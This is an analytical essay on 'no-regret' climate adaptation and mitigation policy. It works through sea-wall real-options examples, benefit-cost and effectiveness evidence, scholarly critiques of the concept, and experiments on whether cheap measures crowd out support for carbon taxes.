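A town that can't foresee the sea level gets both the lowest expected cost and the smallest maximum regret by building the strengthened wall, even though that wall is not the cheapest choice in either column. The high wall's regret of 40 is the cost of over-adaptation, and the basic wall's regret of 50 is the cost of under-adaptation.

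The stronger foundations are a low-regret measure. They cost the town 10 and save it 55 (90 minus 35) if the sea rises. At even odds the expected saving is 27.5, so the expected gain over the basic wall is 17.5. The town is buying what economists call a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later at a known cost. Hallegatte and colleagues explain that real options analysis adds the value of the options a project creates to its ordinary net benefit and subtracts the value of those it destroys.

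The strengthened wall has the lowest expected cost for any probability of sea-level rise between about 18% and 86%, not just for even odds. A councillor who puts the chance at 20% and one who puts it at 80% should therefore vote for the same wall. A councillor who is certain that the sea will not rise should vote against it, since that person would expect the extra 10 to be wasted.

The example ignores when the costs fall, and accounting for this weakens the case for the strengthened wall. If the costs of a rising sea come in 30 years and the town discounts at 4% a year, the later cost of 90 is worth about 28 today and the later cost of 35 about 11. The basic wall then has an expected cost of 73.9 and the strengthened wall 75.4, so the town should build the basic wall and pay for a new one if it has to. At 3%, the strengthened wall is again slightly cheaper. Paying for flexibility is worthwhile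 when it costs little and may be needed soon.

The UK Treasury published a similar example in 2009. According to *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, a standard wall costs 75, an upgradeable wall costs 50 plus another 50 for the upgrade, and low and high sea-level rise are equally likely. If the town upgrades only when the sea rises a lot, the upgradeable wall's expected cost is also 75 before discounting. *Real options analysis* reports that the upgradeable wall is still better overall, presumably in part because it can cope with a high sea.

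The gain from a measure that buys time depends on what planners learn in the meantime. *Real options for coastal adaptation*, a factsheet from Australia's CoastAdapt, explains that real options analysis treats uncertainty as something that may resolve over time. The method suits sea-level rise fairly well, because planners can measure it as it happens. It suits rare floods less well, because natural variation can hide a change in their frequency for a long time. Waiting is also not always cheaper, since adapting in many small steps may, as Willows and colleagues point out, cost more overall than carrying out one long-term plan.

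British flood planners have been slow to build this way. The Environment Agency's *Accounting for adaptive capacity in FCERM options appraisal*, a study of how officials assess flood and coastal erosion schemes, found that they still tended to prefer precautionary schemes, although national policy encourages adaptive ones. One obstacle was the lack of clear methods for valuing flexibility. The preference is understandable, because a high wall built today protects the town even if a later council forgets about the problem. With the strengthened wall, somebody has to watch the sea, find the 35 and start work in time, or the town will have spent 70 and have only the protection of a basic wall. Willows and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who delays a measure should set, in advance, the level of risk at which to reconsider the decision, and review it regularly.

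## Has no-regret adaptation made people safer?

No-regret adaptation has almost certainly made people safer in Bangladesh. A cyclone killed about 500,000 people there in 1970, and a stronger one killed about 140,000 in 1991. The government then set up early-warning systems, coastal shelters and search-and-rescue teams, with foreign money and technical help. When Cyclone Sidr, about as strong as the 1991 storm, struck in November 2007, about 3,000 people died. Lykke Andersen of the Institute for Advanced Development Studies gives these figures in a policy brief for PEGNet (2015), a research network on poverty and growth. Cyclones would hit Bangladesh even without climate change, so the programme would have been worth having anyway.

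Three storms are a small sample, and two cyclones of the same strength can do very different damage depending on where and when they come ashore. Bangladesh also became richer, and Andersen credits economic progress along with the warnings and shelters. Still, a 98% fall in deaths between similar storms is hard to attribute to luck. Most other adaptation measures have no comparable death counts, and the evidence for them is largely forecasts.

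### What the benefit-cost figures contain

*The macroeconomic case for investing in climate adaptation* (Rising, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly 300 studies of climate damage and adaptation. It puts the typical benefit-cost ratio of adaptation at about 4:1, based on 15 of those studies.

To calculate such a ratio for a flood wall, an analyst models the average yearly damage from the same floods with and without the wall, and counts the difference as the benefit. Suppose a wall costs 30 and cuts the expected damage from 10 a year to 4. Over 50 years, at a discount rate of 5%, the saving of 6 a year is worth about 110 today, so the ratio is about 3.7:1. The avoided damage usually remains a model estimate even after the wall is built, because few walls face enough floods in their first years for anyone to check it.

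The table gives the estimates that Rising and colleagues collected for the usual measures.

| Measure | Estimate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning systems | $4 to $36 of benefits per $1 | National and regional assessments, most of which leave out what people spend on responding to a warning |
| Flood protection | Median of $3 per $1, average of $6 | Reviews of many projects |
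| Cyclone shelters in Bangladesh | $1.10 to $1.60 per $1 | A calculation that assumes a 1% chance of a cyclone each year |
| Coastal embankments in Bangladesh | $2.90 to $5.10 per $1 | Recalculated on completion, with a flood model |
| Early warnings in the Pacific islands | Return of 19% a year, later 14.9% | Forecast on approval, then recalculated on completion |

The completion figures are more reliable than the forecasts because the analysts know by then what was built and what it cost. But nobody measured the losses avoided. In the Pacific project, the appraisers assumed that better warnings would cut losses and casualties by 20%. On completion, the analysts counted only the benefits they could quantify directly, which lowered the return. The return ranges from about 10% to 20% if the assumed cut in losses is changed by five percentage points either way.

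The shelters show that a measure can save many lives and still only just pass the test. If their benefits rise and fall with the frequency of cyclones, the shelters pay for themselves only where a cyclone strikes at least once every 110 to 160 years.

The World Resources Institute (WRI), a Washington research group, calculated a much higher average than 4:1 in *Strengthening the Investment Case for Climate Adaptation* (2025). Its researchers analysed 320 investments that development banks and climate funds approved between 2014 and 2024 for agriculture, water, health and infrastructure in 12 countries. The investments cost $133 billion, and their appraisers forecast $1.4 trillion in benefits over ten years, or more than $10.50 for each dollar.

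The average return in the same study is 27% a year, which is hard to reconcile with the $10.50. An investment that returned 27% a year in equal instalments would pay back about $3 per dollar over ten years. To reach $10.50, most of the benefits would have to arrive near the end of the decade, or a few large projects would have to return far more than the average.

According to an article about the study on WRI's website, over 65% of the benefits that appraisers valued in money, such as new jobs and higher farm output, do not depend on a climate disaster. On those figures, the investments would return almost $7 per dollar even if no disaster ever struck, so as a group they would easily count as no-regret.

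One reason for doubt is the choice of baseline. In Hubei, China, a rural development project pays for better irrigation and drainage, and its expected gains in productivity and resilience exceed the flood losses it should prevent. Farmers would benefit from these improvements whether or not the project was called adaptation, and a ministry that mainly wants higher yields should compare it with other ways of raising them.

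The other doubt is whether the benefits will occur. The home-insulation programme in Michigan had also passed a cost test on paper. WRI's researchers think their totals are probably too low, because only 8% of the appraisals put a money value on every kind of benefit. They may be right about the omissions, but benefits that were counted can still fail to appear. *Strengthening the investment case for climate adaptation* reports that complete public data on projected and realized benefits are lacking.

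Rising and colleagues found no bias towards optimism, but they tested for it by comparing leading projects with estimates for whole countries, and they concede that the country estimates may have been calibrated on those projects. Their figures for yearly returns, with a median of about 25%, all come from WRI and so don't independently confirm WRI's result.

### A good return can leave most of the harm

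A measure can also be good value for money without making people much safer. A town that expects 100 in flood damage and spends 1 to prevent 4 of it gets a benefit-cost ratio of 4 to 1 but still faces 96 in damage.

Rising and colleagues therefore report a second measure, the adaptation effectiveness ratio:

effectiveness = (damage without the measure − damage with it) ÷ damage without the measure

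Early-warning systems score about 0.20, since a warning doesn't weaken the storm. City plans for heat waves often score between 0.4 and 0.8, measured by deaths avoided. Across 26 studies, the central estimate for all adaptation is 0.14 worldwide and only 0.03 in poorer countries.

The estimates cluster below 0.05 and above 0.10. Some of the low ones come from studies that measured, after the fact, how a broad policy affected a large population. The high ones are typically forecasts for particular projects. Rising and colleagues don't say which to believe, but note that a well-chosen local project should do better than a broad policy. That is reasonable, but overly high forecasts would produce the same pattern.

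*Climate Change Adaptation* (2024), a World Bank review, found a larger effect. It pooled studies of adaptations people had actually made and found that they offset 46% of climate losses on average. Firms did better than households and farmers, and purely private efforts tended to do less than public infrastructure. Much of the difference between 46% and 14% probably arises because a review of observed adaptations covers cases where people did adapt. Neither figure accounts for cost, so neither shows whether the measures were no-regret.

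Few studies can separate a policy's effect from everything else that was changing. The research group Climate Impact Lab keeps an inventory of those that can, such as randomized trials. It warns in its *Inclusion and classification criteria* that many of these studies cover protection against short-run weather and can't show whether the same policy would work as well in a different climate.

The broader literature offers even less evidence. *A systematic global stocktake of evidence on human adaptation to climate change* screened more than 48,000 articles and found 1,682 that documented people adapting. The actions were mostly fragmented, local and incremental, and there was negligible evidence that they had reduced risk. This doesn't show that the measures failed, but it means that most of the confidence in no-regret adaptation comes from reasoning and forecasts.

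### Seventy-one endorsements and three criticisms

In *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide* (2013), Preston, Mustelin and Maloney checked whether researchers had examined the no-regret idea critically. They listed eight rules of thumb that they thought writers on adaptation repeated without much scrutiny, including that adaptation is local, that it is urgent and that it should start with no-regret measures. For each rule, they searched Google Scholar for documents from 2003 to 2012 that contained "climate change", "adaptation" and a phrase typical of the rule. They then judged from the passage around the phrase whether its author endorsed the rule, criticized it or did neither.

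For no-regret, low-regret and win-win measures, they found 108 documents. In 71 of them the authors endorsed the idea, and in three they criticized it. The passages in the other 34 were neutral, for example because they only defined a term or turned out to be about something else.

The method can detect disagreement, since Preston and colleagues found about as many critics as supporters of the claim that reacting to disasters is worse than planning ahead. But searching for a phrase mainly finds people who like it, and would miss critics who wrote about trade-offs without using the phrase. The researchers also chose the eight rules partly from criticisms they had already published. And a rule that nearly everyone endorses may simply be a good one, so the count shows how little people argued about no-regret measures, but not whether they should have argued more.

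Their own first criticism is that other writers define the term inconsistently and use it without saying whose regret counts. A ban on building on a flood plain may benefit a city under any climate, but the landowner regrets it immediately.

They also object that calling a measure no-regret implies that any harm to third parties is acceptable, that losing whatever else the money could have bought is acceptable too, and that the people affected agree. The lost alternative is the problem for the town that can afford to fix its leaking mains or build a flood defence but not both. A defender can answer that planners should compare alternatives for every measure, whatever they call it, and that a cheap measure displaces little. This answer works for a warning system that costs a few million dollars, but it is weaker for a health service or a national drainage programme, which compete with everything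 else in the budget.

The most serious charge is that no-regret measures are too small. Preston and colleagues consider them conservative by nature and expect them to reach their limits quickly. Governments would then have to follow promptly with more ambitious steps, which is less likely because people tend to stop after one action. The paper quotes the IPCC, which in 2012 called low-regret measures "starting points". Preston and colleagues write that practitioners should be encouraged to take such measures, but that successful adaptation may often require accepting a real risk of being wrong.

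Many of the measures can fairly be criticized as too small, though perhaps not all. Bangladesh's cyclone warnings and shelters were justified by the storms the country already faced, and they cut the death toll of a cyclone from more than 100,000 to fewer than 10,000.

### Why preparing for today's weather may not be enough

In *The dynamics of vulnerability*, Dilling, Daly and colleagues (2015) review research on natural hazards and adaptation, and dispute the assumption that protecting people better against today's weather also prepares them better for a changed climate. They think such protection is useful but may be insufficient, and that it sometimes creates new vulnerabilities. An earlier presentation by the group, *The Dynamics of Vulnerability and Implications for Climate Change Adaptation*, lists six reasons for their position and reports results from interviews about drought with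 managers of American city water systems.

Vulnerability depends on the size of the hazard. Mangroves greatly reduce damage from moderate coastal floods but reduce it much less in extreme ones, according to Rising and colleagues. A village that planted mangroves after a bad year would be safer in most years but might be little safer in the worst one.

Getting through a bad season is also different from adjusting to a permanent change. Of 19 cities in the interviews, 13 had ordered people to cut their water use during a drought. Residents can let their lawns die for one summer, but if the river carries less water every year, the city needs another source or far fewer lawns.

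Andersen notes that a growing number of people live on coasts exposed to tropical cyclones, so losses may keep rising even if the storms stay the same. If a village's population doubles, a shelter that used to hold everyone will have room for only half of them.

Nine of the 19 cities thought their response to drought had left them better positioned. They may be right about droughts like the last one, but that confidence could make a council less willing to pay for protection against a longer one.

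A sensible response to today's weather can also use up flexibility needed later, and ten of the 19 cities mentioned such a loss. The best-known form is demand hardening, in which people who already save water have little left to cut. Suppose a city uses 100 units of water a year, 25 of them on lawns, and can ban lawn watering in a drought. It pays residents to replace most of their lawns, which permanently saves 20 units a year. If the city keeps the saved water in reserve, it is safer. If it lets new housing use the water, it can house a quarter more people, but total use climbs back to 100 units, of which only about 6 go on lawns. When a drought then cuts the supply to 85, banning lawn watering still leaves the city about 9 units short. Whether the conservation programme was no-regret therefore depends on a later decision about housing.

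Finally, a measure can move the problem to someone else. A utility that persuades its customers to use less water also sells less, while its pipes and treatment plants cost as much as before. It may then raise its prices, which hurts poor households most. The presentation lists lost revenue, unfairness and water quality problems among the side effects of saving water.

These reasons are persuasive as warnings, but the group has limited evidence that the problems they describe have made places worse off. The presentation leaves open how much demand hardening will matter as the climate changes, and the managers were generally satisfied with their conservation programmes. Dilling and colleagues conclude that planners should drop "no regrets" and talk about trade-offs, at least in industrialized countries with well-resourced water systems. The restriction is sensible, because hardening is a reasonable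 concern for a city that already has reliable water, but a town whose supply fails every dry season has more to gain from fixing it.

### The case for starting with today's weather

Andersen, by contrast, argues that most of the harm comes from the weather people already have, so protection against it should come first and will also help with whatever comes later. In the world's longest temperature series, 357 years of monthly records from central England, the long-term warming trend explains only 3.7% of the variation. Andersen concludes that stopping climate change would solve only about 4% of the world's climate problems.

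That inference is too quick, because temperature variation isn't a measure of harm. The percentage also depends on how fast the climate warms, so a figure from past records may not hold for the future that planners are building for. The 4% figure comes from English records in which the temperature rose by about a quarter of a degree Celsius per century. If the same place warmed by 3°C in one century, with the same variation from month to month, the trend would account for about 28% of that century's variation.

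The practical argument holds up better. Bangladesh had suffered more than half of all recorded deaths from tropical cyclones, although only about 1% of the world's tropical storms hit it. Exposure to storms alone can't explain that, and the later fall in deaths suggests that the country could do a great deal about the other causes. Andersen also recommends measures against diarrhoea, malaria and intestinal worms, because extreme weather killed fewer than a million people even in the worst decade on record, while diarrhoea killed about 15 million children in the ten years before Andersen wrote. A government that followed this advice would spend much of its adaptation budget on ordinary public health, which protects people in a poor country at low cost but can't replace a sea wall where the coast is sinking.

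Andersen doesn't propose to stop there either. The brief recommends "flexible and iterative adaptation", with attention to city planning and building codes that will bind people for decades. So both sides would install the warning system, but they disagree about whether it should count as preparation for the climate of 2080. Dilling and colleagues have the better case, because protection against familiar storms may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

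### Measures that backfire and harm that remains

An adaptation measure is maladaptive if it leaves people more vulnerable or raises emissions. Acting on a forecast can lead to maladaptation, as can ignoring one. Preston and colleagues cite Melbourne, where officials justified large new water projects partly by long-term projections of declining rainfall. Barnett and O'Neill judged the projects maladaptive. A strict no-regret rule offers some protection against that mistake, because it would have required the projects to be worthwhile even without the decline.

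The rule offers less protection against slower harms, such as the construction that a sea wall attracts, so checking a measure once, against today's weather, isn't enough to keep it no-regret. Preston and colleagues warn that hasty decisions made in a crisis, with poor information and little agreement about values, can also lead to maladaptation.

Some measures underperform. In Vietnam, planners estimated that using mangroves to protect an industrial zone would return about 19% to 32% a year if the trees grew and protected the shore well. If they protected it poorly, the return would be only a few per cent, which would fail most cost tests.

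Even adaptation that works leaves much of the harm in place. Rising and colleagues estimate that, without further adaptation, climate change could reduce average income per head by about 8% by 2050 under high emissions, with a range of 3% to 15%. If adaptation prevented 14% of that loss, their central estimate of its effectiveness, people would still be almost 7% poorer. If it prevented 46%, the World Bank's figure, they would be about 4% poorer. These figures are rough because the 8% leaves out most damage from floods and tropical cyclones, against which warnings and defences are especially effective. Rising and colleagues expect adaptation to stop being cost-effective beyond some level of warming, and they warn against treating it as an alternative to cutting emissions.

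### Plans, money and work in 2026

In its 2025 Adaptation Gap Report, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) counted 172 of 197 countries with a national adaptation plan, strategy or policy, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. The plans of 36 countries were out of date.

Evidence of action is patchier. Almost 100 countries have reported on adaptation under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, according to a summary by the London School of Economics (LSE). They listed more than 1,600 actions, according to UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* (2025). A list of actions shows that governments are active, but not how many people are safer.

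The 2026 edition, *Ready? Not*, was published on 4 November. UNEP estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, as Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026) reports. In 2024 they received between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in international public money for adaptation, about a tenth of that and only $1 billion more than the year before. Governments agreed at the 2025 climate conference in Brazil to try to triple this funding by 2035, which would cover 20% to 29% of the need after inflation. The comparison leaves out what developing countries spend from their own budgets, and the need is a modelled figure that includes much besides no-regret measures. But no-regret measures are supposed to protect people in today's climate, and Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, said, "The world is not ready to adapt to current climatic conditions".

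Even if a typical project returns $4 for every $1, adaptation lacks money, partly because the $4 is mostly not cash. Rising and colleagues report that the purely financial return is often much lower than the economic one, because nobody pays the government for preventing a death or a flood. That matters to a finance minister who has to repay a loan. According to allAfrica (2026), UNEP expects private investors to close only 15% to 20% of the funding gap in publicly oriented adaptation.

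Besides a lack of money, UNEP blames weak institutions, especially poor coordination between sectors and levels of government. Countries that have already suffered damage also face complicated application procedures. In its first round, the new international fund for loss and damage had $342 million and received requests for $2.8 billion.

On the day of UNEP's report, the World Health Organization urged governments to adopt six climate and health measures that it thinks could save 1.6 million lives a year. They include heat warnings, water and sanitation systems that withstand climate change, and cleaner household fuels, all of which would fit most lists of no-regret measures. It also wants fossil fuel prices to reflect the harm they do to health, which it estimates could save 1.2 million lives a year through cleaner air. If that figure is part of the 1.6 million, as it appears to be, about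 three-quarters of the lives saved would depend on making fossil fuels more expensive.

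## Did cheap measures postpone costly mitigation?

Critics of no-regrets policies say that they postponed costly measures, such as carbon prices and binding limits, that would have cut emissions much further. The criticism is right only if governments would have adopted those measures sooner without the no-regrets slogan or the cheap programmes, and rising emissions can't prove that.

A no-regrets policy could delay costly mitigation by giving officials a reason to refuse targets, by satisfying the public with cheap measures and weakening support for stronger ones, or by leaving a country with equipment that makes later cuts harder. There is good evidence that officials in the United States and Australia used the policy to refuse targets, but they would probably have refused anyway. In experiments, cheap measures sometimes reduce support for a carbon tax, though the effect is mostly small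 and researchers have found simple ways to prevent it. The equipment problem, known as lock-in, is the most serious of the three, but it came mainly from leaving the costly measures undone.

### A reason to refuse targets

A no-regrets policy lets a government refuse anything that has a net cost without looking indifferent to climate change, because it can point to a list of programmes. The clearest case is April 1992, when the White House rejected a target that, by its own analysis, existing programmes would nearly meet. Howard's government in Australia similarly refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol over a very small estimated cost.

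Both governments refused deliberately and openly gave cost as their reason. It is less clear that the "no regrets" slogan changed their decisions. Bush's advisers distrusted the science and feared for American industry, so they had enough reasons to refuse a target without the slogan. It probably made the refusal easier to defend abroad, which may have helped the United States get a convention without binding limits.

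*Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) sorts 12 arguments of this kind into four groups. The arguments accept that climate change is real but justify doing little about it. Lamb and colleagues started with a list drawn from their own experience as social scientists, then refined it using testimony submitted to the Massachusetts legislature and media reports from four countries. The last column of the table adds the nearest parallel to each from the history of no-regrets policy.

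| Group | Question that the speaker answers "no" | Arguments | Nearest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Is it our responsibility to act? | Individuals should act; other countries emit more; others would take advantage of us | Australia's condition that other major emitters take similar action |
| Push non-transformative solutions | Are transformative changes necessary? | Technology will solve it; fossil fuels are part of the solution; we are already leaders; carrots without sticks | Voluntary programmes such as Green Lights |
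| Emphasize the downsides | Is mitigation worth its cost? | It hurts the poor; it threatens prosperity; policy must not risk losing public support | The White House's cost estimates |
| Surrender | Is mitigation still possible? | Change is impossible; it is too late | None |

The closest match is "no sticks, just carrots", the argument that governments should use only voluntary policies. Lamb and colleagues illustrate it with Germany's Free Democratic Party, which praised efficiency for cutting emissions and improving life but refused to mandate sustainable behaviour. The match isn't exact, because compulsory appliance standards can also pass the no-regret test.

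The typology helps identify an argument that could cause delay, but it can't show that the argument did. Lamb and colleagues don't attribute motives to the people they quote, and they acknowledge that the arguments often contain partial truths. Thatcher and Sununu both favoured no-regret measures, but Thatcher wanted binding commitments to follow. In his commentary *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (2020), the social scientist Paul Stern adds that people who want strong action can also delay it, as when campaigners insist on transformational change to the exclusion of smaller steps.

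### Were there votes for anything stronger?

Defenders of no-regrets policies reply that costly mitigation would have failed anyway, and American experience in 1993 strongly supports them. That February, Bill Clinton proposed a broad tax on the energy content of fuels. The House of Representatives narrowly passed it, but senators from Clinton's own party blocked it, and Congress instead raised the tax on motor fuel by 4.3 cents a gallon. The administration published its mostly voluntary climate plan that October. The government fell back on cheap measures only after the costly one had failed, which suggests that the cheap measures did not displace it.

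In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. Senators opposed signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy, or that set new limits for rich countries without commitments from developing countries in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted five months later, set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it but never submitted it to the Senate, where approval would have needed 67 votes.

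The unanimous vote probably exaggerates the opposition. Senators who wanted a treaty could support the resolution as advice to the negotiators, and a treaty with a modest cost would not necessarily have caused "serious harm". Years of official statements that costly action was premature may also have influenced the Senate. But coal states and energy-intensive industries had strong reasons of their own to object, and it is very unlikely that 67 senators would have voted for Kyoto even without the idea of "no regrets".

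Several European countries combined cheap and costly measures. Finland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark introduced carbon taxes between 1990 and 1992 while also promoting energy efficiency, and the European Union started its emissions trading system in 2005. Cheap measures therefore don't rule out costly ones, but they could still reduce support for them. Psychologists and economists have tested directly whether they do.

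### Experiments on crowding out

People who believe that cheap measures are already dealing with a problem see less reason to pay for expensive ones. Researchers call this crowding out. To study this effect, some remind people of what they already do for the environment, and others offer them a cheap policy alongside a costly one.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the Japanese government urged people to save electricity. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan and gave half of them a checklist to mark the energy-saving actions they had taken. He asked everyone whether they supported a higher tax on carbon emissions. Those who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017). When Werfel later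 sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it, opposition grew most among those who ticked the most boxes. A checklist with a single easy action had no effect.

Werfel suggests that people felt they had done enough. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment varied only the reminder. Everyone in Japan had lived through the same campaign, so the experiment can't show whether the campaign itself reduced support for the tax.

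In 2019, three American researchers published six experiments that came closer to the choice governments face. The cheap policy was a nudge, a measure that steers people without compelling them. Electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The costly policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only adopt or reject the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In later experiments, the researchers changed the order of the questions about the two policies.

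| Participants and design | Support for the tax without the nudge, or asked first | Support for the tax with the nudge, or asked second |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| About 400 people online, tax described neutrally | 72% | 63% |
| About 400 people online, higher prices emphasized | 46% | 38% |
| About 400 people online, higher prices emphasized again | 45% | 26% |
| The same, with a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% |
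| About 400 people online, one policy at a time | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, one policy at a time | 76% | 59% |

Support fell in every test with the energy nudge, though in the second and third rows the drop could be due to chance. The pension result rules out a simple dislike of adopting two policies at once, because people gave up the tax only when the nudge appeared to address the same problem. More than half of the graduates surveyed had worked in jobs that influenced public policy, so their answers are also relevant to the 1990s, when officials made most of the decisions.

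Participants could choose both policies, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. Many may have overestimated the nudge. On average they rated it at least as effective as the tax, although a tax would cut emissions far more. In the final experiment, 70% supported the tax when asked about it first, and 60% when asked about the nudge first. Support for the tax rose to 72% when the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect, and to 73% when they explained that the tax revenue could be used to cut other taxes. Support for the nudge hardly changed.

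Later studies suggest a smaller and less reliable effect. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, repeated Werfel's checklist with 3,182 Americans and a state carbon tax of $50 a ton. They described the tax to some participants as a cost to individuals, about $60 a month for the average consumer, and to others as a cost to industry. The checklist reduced support only when the tax fell on individuals, and only by 0.16 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small. The description of the tax had a much larger effect. In the groups without a checklist, support was almost a full standard deviation higher when industry appeared to pay.

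In the second study, with 1,599 people, about 50% of those without a checklist supported the tax. Support was 45% among those who completed the checklist, a difference that could be due to chance, and 57% among those who also wrote about how their actions reflected their values and identity. Combining the two studies, Sparkman and colleagues estimate that the checklist alone reduces support by 0.12 standard deviations. They mention the carbon fee that Washington State voters rejected in 2018 as a case where such margins can matter, but it lost by about 43% to 57%, so five more points of support would not have passed it.

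Other experiments found results on both sides:

- In New Zealand, 1,846 owners of small rural properties answered questions about climate policy. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that reading about the importance of individual action reduced their support for climate policy in agriculture.
- Three surveys of almost 6,000 Americans in total found that reminders of past actions did not make people less willing to act collectively. According to the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*, the reminders raised support for a carbon tax on companies and had no effect on support for one on individuals.
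- An experiment that taught people which lifestyle changes cut emissions most made them more willing to adopt those changes, but less willing to commit to voting or demonstrating for the climate, as Stanford News' *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) reports.
- Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, showed people in Iran and Australia different mixtures of lifestyle changes and government policies. The mixture made no difference to their support for government action.

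The last result is weaker than the title suggests. The larger Australian experiment had about 200 people in each of its three groups, enough to detect a moderate effect but too few to detect one of 0.12 standard deviations. Ghasemi and colleagues also found that members of the general Australian public who reported encountering more individual solutions in daily life supported climate policy slightly less.

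The same group has since followed almost 2,800 Australians from 2021 to 2024. People who recycled, cycled or changed their diet were also more likely to sign petitions and support climate policies. But *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either* (Lyne, 2026) reports that when someone did more of these private actions in one year, they were neither more nor less politically engaged the next. Support for climate policy fell slightly over the period, while personal habits stayed about the same. This is the best evidence against lasting crowding out among the public, because it tracks people's behaviour over years rather than their survey answers a few minutes after a reminder. However, it covers private habits, and the announcement of a government programme may affect voters differently.

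The experiments support a limited version of the claim that cheap measures postpone costly ones. Crowding out is most likely when people think a small measure is enough and expect to pay for the large one themselves. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) therefore recommends presenting small steps as part of a larger goal. Governments in the 1990s often did the opposite. The EPA, for example, credited its programmes with savings it had not checked. Exaggerating the benefits of cheap measures is the practice most likely to weaken support for a tax, but no experiment shows that it changed the outcome of a real vote.

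### Stopping after one step

A related idea, the single-action bias, is that people facing a new threat tend to take one protective step and then stop, even when further steps would be worthwhile. The psychologist Elke Weber first noticed it in a study of Illinois farmers, as she recalls in *Seeing Is Believing*. Some farmers wanted the government to respond to climate change, others planned to change how they farmed, and others looked for financial protection, but none considered doing more than one of these. Weber's explanation is that people act partly to relieve worry, and the first action relieves it even if it does little to reduce the danger.

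Interviews with farmers can suggest such a bias but can't establish it. A farmer may have good reasons to choose only one response, since each costs money and a second may add little. *Values, bias, and stressors affect intentions to adapt* offers stronger evidence from a survey in which residents of New York neighbourhoods flooded by Hurricane Sandy chose between hypothetical packages of flood protection. It concludes that taking a modest measure can strongly discourage people from taking a more protective one. But homeowners who have already reduced their risk gain less from reducing it again, so some may have chosen sensibly.

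*One and done*, a study of how households prepare for floods, found the reverse. People who had already altered their homes were more likely to intend further alterations, as were those who planned another measure. This doesn't disprove the bias either, because people with money, skills and a house of their own find every measure easier.

The evidence for the single-action bias is therefore mixed for households and weaker still for climate policy. Weber's explanation depends on the first step relieving worry, but in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006), she argued that global warming tends not to provoke a strong emotional response, which would leave less worry to relieve. Governments also don't always stop after one step. For example, they tightened the Montreal Protocol after adopting it.

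### Cheapest first and lock-in

Delay means faster cuts later, even if cheap measures have no effect on politics, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and can emit only 2,000 more in total. If it starts now, it can reach zero in 40 years by cutting 2.5 units a year. If no-regret measures hold its emissions at 100 for ten years, it uses up half the allowance. It then has 20 years to reach zero and must cut 5 units a year instead of 2.5.

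This is an argument only against stopping at no-regret measures. Without them, emissions would have grown during the ten years, and the country would have had even less time.

The order in which a government acts can also cause lock-in. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte (2014), in *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures*, showed that it is not always right to start with the cheapest options, because some expensive ones take decades to carry out. For example, a hypothetical country needs to cut emissions by 50 units in 20 years. Efficiency can provide 10 of them within a few years. Replacing power stations can provide the other 40, but builders and factories can manage only 2 a year, so the work would take all 20 years.

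| Plan | Cut after 10 years | Cut after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency now, power stations from year 11 | 10 | 30 |
| Both from the start | 30 | 50 |

If the government sets a target of 10 units for the first decade, efficiency alone meets it at the lowest cost, and the plan looks like a success even though the country can no longer reach 50. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte similarly argued that relying on the cheapest options to meet Europe's 2020 target could have put its 2050 target out of reach.

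Some cheap measures, such as more efficient coal plants, add to the problem directly. In 2019, Tong and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if people used them as in the past. That was more than the world could emit and still have a good chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The estimate shows that lock-in is large, but lock-in can't be blamed mainly on no-regrets policies. About 40% of those emissions would come from China, where electricity demand was growing fast and coal was cheap. A cheap fossil-fuel measure also doesn't always prevent a cleaner one later. After switching from coal to gas, Britain built many wind farms and closed its last coal power station in 2024. It still relies on gas for a large part of its electricity, though, so the early switch had a lasting drawback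 as well as a benefit.

### Can early steps make later ones easier?

Early measures can also build support for stricter ones instead of crowding them out. Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015), in *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, argued that support for clean industries creates a group of companies and workers who gain from further climate policy. Most of the countries and regions that had a carbon price had first supported renewable energy. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, described the same order in California and the European Union. Early policies created interest groups and lowered the cost of clean technology, which made a carbon price easier to adopt.

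The European carbon market started out weak, and governments later strengthened it. A permit to emit a tonne of CO2 cost less than €10 for much of the 2010s, because there were far too many permits. After governments reduced the surplus, the price rose above €80 in 2022. A stricter market might have failed to win approval in 2005.

The order of events doesn't prove that one policy caused the next, since places with environmentally minded voters would tend to adopt both. Also, a policy that is easy to pass may not pay for itself. Germany guaranteed the owners of solar panels prices far above the market rate for 20 years, and its electricity customers paid the difference. The policy was popular with the owners and helped make solar power cheap worldwide, but it would have failed the no-regret test when it began. The research on sequencing therefore supports starting with measures that create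 new groups with a stake in decarbonization, which no-regret measures may or may not do.

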